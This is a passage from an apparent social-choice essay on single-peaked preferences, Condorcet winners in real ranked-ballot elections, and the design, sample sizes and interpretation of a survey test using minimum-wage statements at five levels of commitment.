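Even people who agree on the dimension may have two peaks on it. Ottonelli and Porello discuss the economist Jonathan Aldred's example of a person who prefers both very short and very long hair to medium-length hair. They reply that this person is judging something else, such as how cool the hair looks. A defender of single-peakedness could similarly say that someone who ranks the versions S, N, M is judging honesty instead of commitment. If this reply is always available, no ranking can count against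 the theory. It is therefore better to fix the commitment axis in advance and count the people whose rankings are not single-peaked on it, whatever their reasons.

Conversely, rankings can all be single-peaked on one axis even when the people ranking don't share a dimension. Porello (2016), in *Single-peakedness and semantic dimensions of preferences*, gives an example of three committee members who rank policies a, b and c. One ranks them c, a, b by productivity, another a, b, c by cost, and the third b, a, c by fairness. All three rankings are single-peaked on the axis c, a, b.

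List and colleagues acknowledge that people may also copy the rankings of politicians they trust. They take the larger change among better-informed participants as a sign that learning matters too. But people who learn more facts may also learn more about what each party wants, so this evidence does not rule out copying.

Black's argument for the median voter depends only on the rankings, so people's reasons for them make no difference to a single majority vote. The reasons do matter for predicting other votes. If people rank S, M and N by commitment itself, similar results should appear on school funding or housing. But if they rank them for unrelated reasons that happen to fit one axis, the results on the minimum wage may be of little use for predicting votes on either topic.

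### Dislike of inaction and dislike of half-measures

Some people like the middle of a policy scale least. Egan (2014), in *"Do Something" Politics and Double-Peaked Policy Preferences*, studied problems that people think current policy handles badly and that have credible solutions on both the left and right. According to the abstract, national surveys show that many Americans prefer both the liberal and the conservative solution to a moderate status quo. They want the government to do something, so their rankings have two peaks on the left-right scale. Such rankings are less common when people disagree about the goal and more common after events that make a problem seem serious.

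The New Haven airport may be an example. The options were more flights, the current service and no flights, and the best axis had the current service in the middle. After the discussion, 19% of participants had rankings that did not fit this axis. Unless they tied options, these participants must have ranked the current service last.

Egan's result suggests that a person who wants action of either kind will rank N last, rather than M, the middle version, because N is the version that does least. That person has two peaks on a line that runs from a firm call for a higher wage, through N, to a firm call for a lower one. But N is at one end of the commitment axis, so the same person would rank the versions S, M, N or M, S, N, and both rankings are single-peaked.

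People rank M last only if they dislike a half-measure more than inaction, like the campaigner who regards M as an empty promise. Many people could feel this way, but Egan's finding is not evidence that they do. An urgent problem could make people impatient with both M and N, so a direct test should include urgent and less urgent topics and count how often people rank each version last.

### Condorcet winners in real ballots

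Large public elections almost always have a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, analysed four collections of ranked ballots.

| Ballots | Number of contests | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

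The online polls were much smaller. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. A small poll is more likely to have a tie between two leading options, which can leave it without a Condorcet winner.

A Condorcet winner is weak evidence that rankings have a single peak. According to a 2006 working paper by List, Luskin and colleagues, a very large group that ranked three options at random would have a Condorcet winner about 91% of the time, or about 75% with five options. Boehmer and Schaar also cite a study of two Irish elections with nine candidates, in which fewer than 5% of voters fitted any one axis, though this was still well above the 0.07% expected by chance.

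Alaska's special congressional election in August 2022 shows how a Condorcet winner can do badly on first-place votes. Nick Begich would have beaten each of the other two main candidates head to head, but he was eliminated first because he had the fewest first-place votes of the three. M could lose in the same way if a platform counted only first places.

Cycles can happen with three options. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick head to head by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Since single-peaked rankings prevent cycles, the voters' rankings could not all have been single-peaked on any axis. A group that votes on S, M and N will usually have a Condorcet winner, but it still needs a rule for cycles.

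### Statements for a direct test

A direct test needs statements that differ in commitment and as little else as possible. The table gives statements about the minimum wage at five levels of commitment, in two directions, assuming the wage is now £11. In the first column, level 1 is S, level 3 is M and level 5 is N.

| Level | For a higher wage | For a lower wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The minimum wage should rise to £15 an hour by 2028. | The minimum wage should fall to £7 an hour by 2028. |
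| 2 | The minimum wage should rise to at least £13 an hour by 2028. | The minimum wage should fall to £9 an hour or less by 2028. |
| 3 | The minimum wage should rise in the next few years. | The minimum wage should fall in the next few years. |
| 4 | The minimum wage should not fall in the next few years. | The minimum wage should not rise in the next few years. |
| 5 | Low pay is a matter government should keep under review. | Low pay is a matter government should keep under review. |

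Researchers use one series of statements calling for a higher wage and another calling for a lower wage to separate how much commitment people like from which policy they support. If every specific statement called for a higher wage, someone who wanted a lower wage would seem to like vagueness. The second series lets researchers check whether that person prefers a vague statement even to a specific one they agree with.

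Judges who do not vote would rate how much each statement rules out. Their ratings would fix the axis before anyone ranked the statements, and researchers would rewrite any series whose order the judges disagreed on. After voting, participants could put the statements in order of commitment. This would show whether participants with double-peaked rankings disliked the middle statements or read the statements differently from the judges.

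Each sentence in the table has 10 to 13 words and uses "should" without words such as "perhaps". The judges would also rate clarity and politeness, so that researchers could replace a statement that people might reject for its tone.

Each participant would say whether they agree with each statement, rank all five, and choose one statement from each of the ten possible pairs. Researchers would randomise the order of the statements and tasks. The rankings would show where a person's peak lies, and the paired choices would show whether a preference changes when only two wordings are visible.

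The paired choices have a different chance baseline from the rankings. If someone chooses at random between S and M, S and N, and M and N, the eight possible sets of answers are equally likely. M loses both of its contests in two of them, so the baseline is 25%. Two other sets form a cycle and do not give a ranking. If researchers drop the people whose answers form a cycle, the baseline returns to one third.

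Some people will answer carelessly, so researchers should repeat part of the ranking task a week later. A person who ranks three versions at random and puts M last the first time has a one-in-three chance of doing so again. Someone who really dislikes M should do so much more often. Without this check, researchers who find that 10% of participants put M last can't rule out that 30% ranked at random and everyone else has a single peak.

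### How many people to ask

The table gives approximate sample sizes for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power).

| Difference to detect | Independent answers needed |
|---|---|
| 25% put M last, against 33% by chance | 240 rankings of three versions |
| 20% put M last, against 33% by chance | 90 rankings of three versions |
| 20% have a single peak over five levels, against 13% by chance | 230 rankings of five versions |
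| 55% prefer S to M, against an even split | 780 paired choices |
| 60% prefer S to M, against an even split | 195 paired choices |

Rankings from the same person are not independent. If each person ranks statements on six topics, and those rankings have a correlation of 0.2, researchers need twice as many rankings. The 240 independent rankings in the first row then become 480, which 80 people could supply.

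The number of topics matters as much as the number of people. Researchers who have a thousand people rank statements about the minimum wage can learn a great deal about preferences on that topic, but very little about preferences on abortion or parking. Suppose they write both series for 20 topics, and 1,600 people each rank one series for each of six topics. Each of the 40 series then gets 240 rankings, which is enough to test it separately. If everyone ranked at random, about two of the 40 tests would still be significant at the 5% level, so researchers should also report an overall estimate.

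Ten paired choices on each of six topics would come to 60 per person, which is probably too many, so each person could make all ten choices for only two of their topics. Some groups could also discuss the topic before they vote, to test whether the change List and colleagues found extends to levels of commitment.

M could still lose even if the rankings beat the chance baseline. If 25% of people put M last, the group's rankings are more orderly than random ones, but that quarter could easily decide the vote between S and M. Researchers should therefore report the share who put M last, with its margin of error, and look separately at the topics on which most people agree with S.

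### How to read the results

Each possible answer to the question leaves a different pattern of first and last places. The table uses three versions for simplicity.

| Result | First places | People who put M last | Head-to-head winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at vagueness | More than half for N | Few | N |
| Peak in the middle | Most for M | Few | M |
| Peak at the specific end | More than half for S | Few | S |
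| Two camps | Split between S and N, neither with more than half | Few | Usually M |
| No single peak | Any pattern | A third or more, and they repeat the answer | Any version with a majority over both others, or none |

The row for two camps is easy to misread. If 48 people rank the versions S, M, N, another 48 rank them N, M, S, and four rank M first, a graph of first places is high at both ends and low in the middle. But every individual ranking has a single peak, and M beats each other version by 52 votes to 48. Researchers therefore have to count the shapes of individual rankings as well as average the scores for each version.

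If preferences peak at vagueness, most people's first choice among the five levels would be level 4 or 5. This should hold in each series among the people who agree with its specific statement. If supporters of a higher wage choose level 1 in their own series and level 5 in the opposing one, they are choosing vagueness only to avoid a position they reject.

The wording of the question could also change these results. Someone certain of £15 may agree most with S but choose M to speak for the group, because they expect others to object to the figure.

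To measure this, researchers could ask a random half of the participants which statement they agree with most, and the other half which one should speak for the group. They would need about 390 people per question to detect a difference between 50% ranking S first under one question and 40% under the other. They could also tell some participants that 60% of the group agrees with S. If these participants chose S as the group's statement more often than those who weren't told, some of the support for M would have come from a mistaken guess about what other people would accept.
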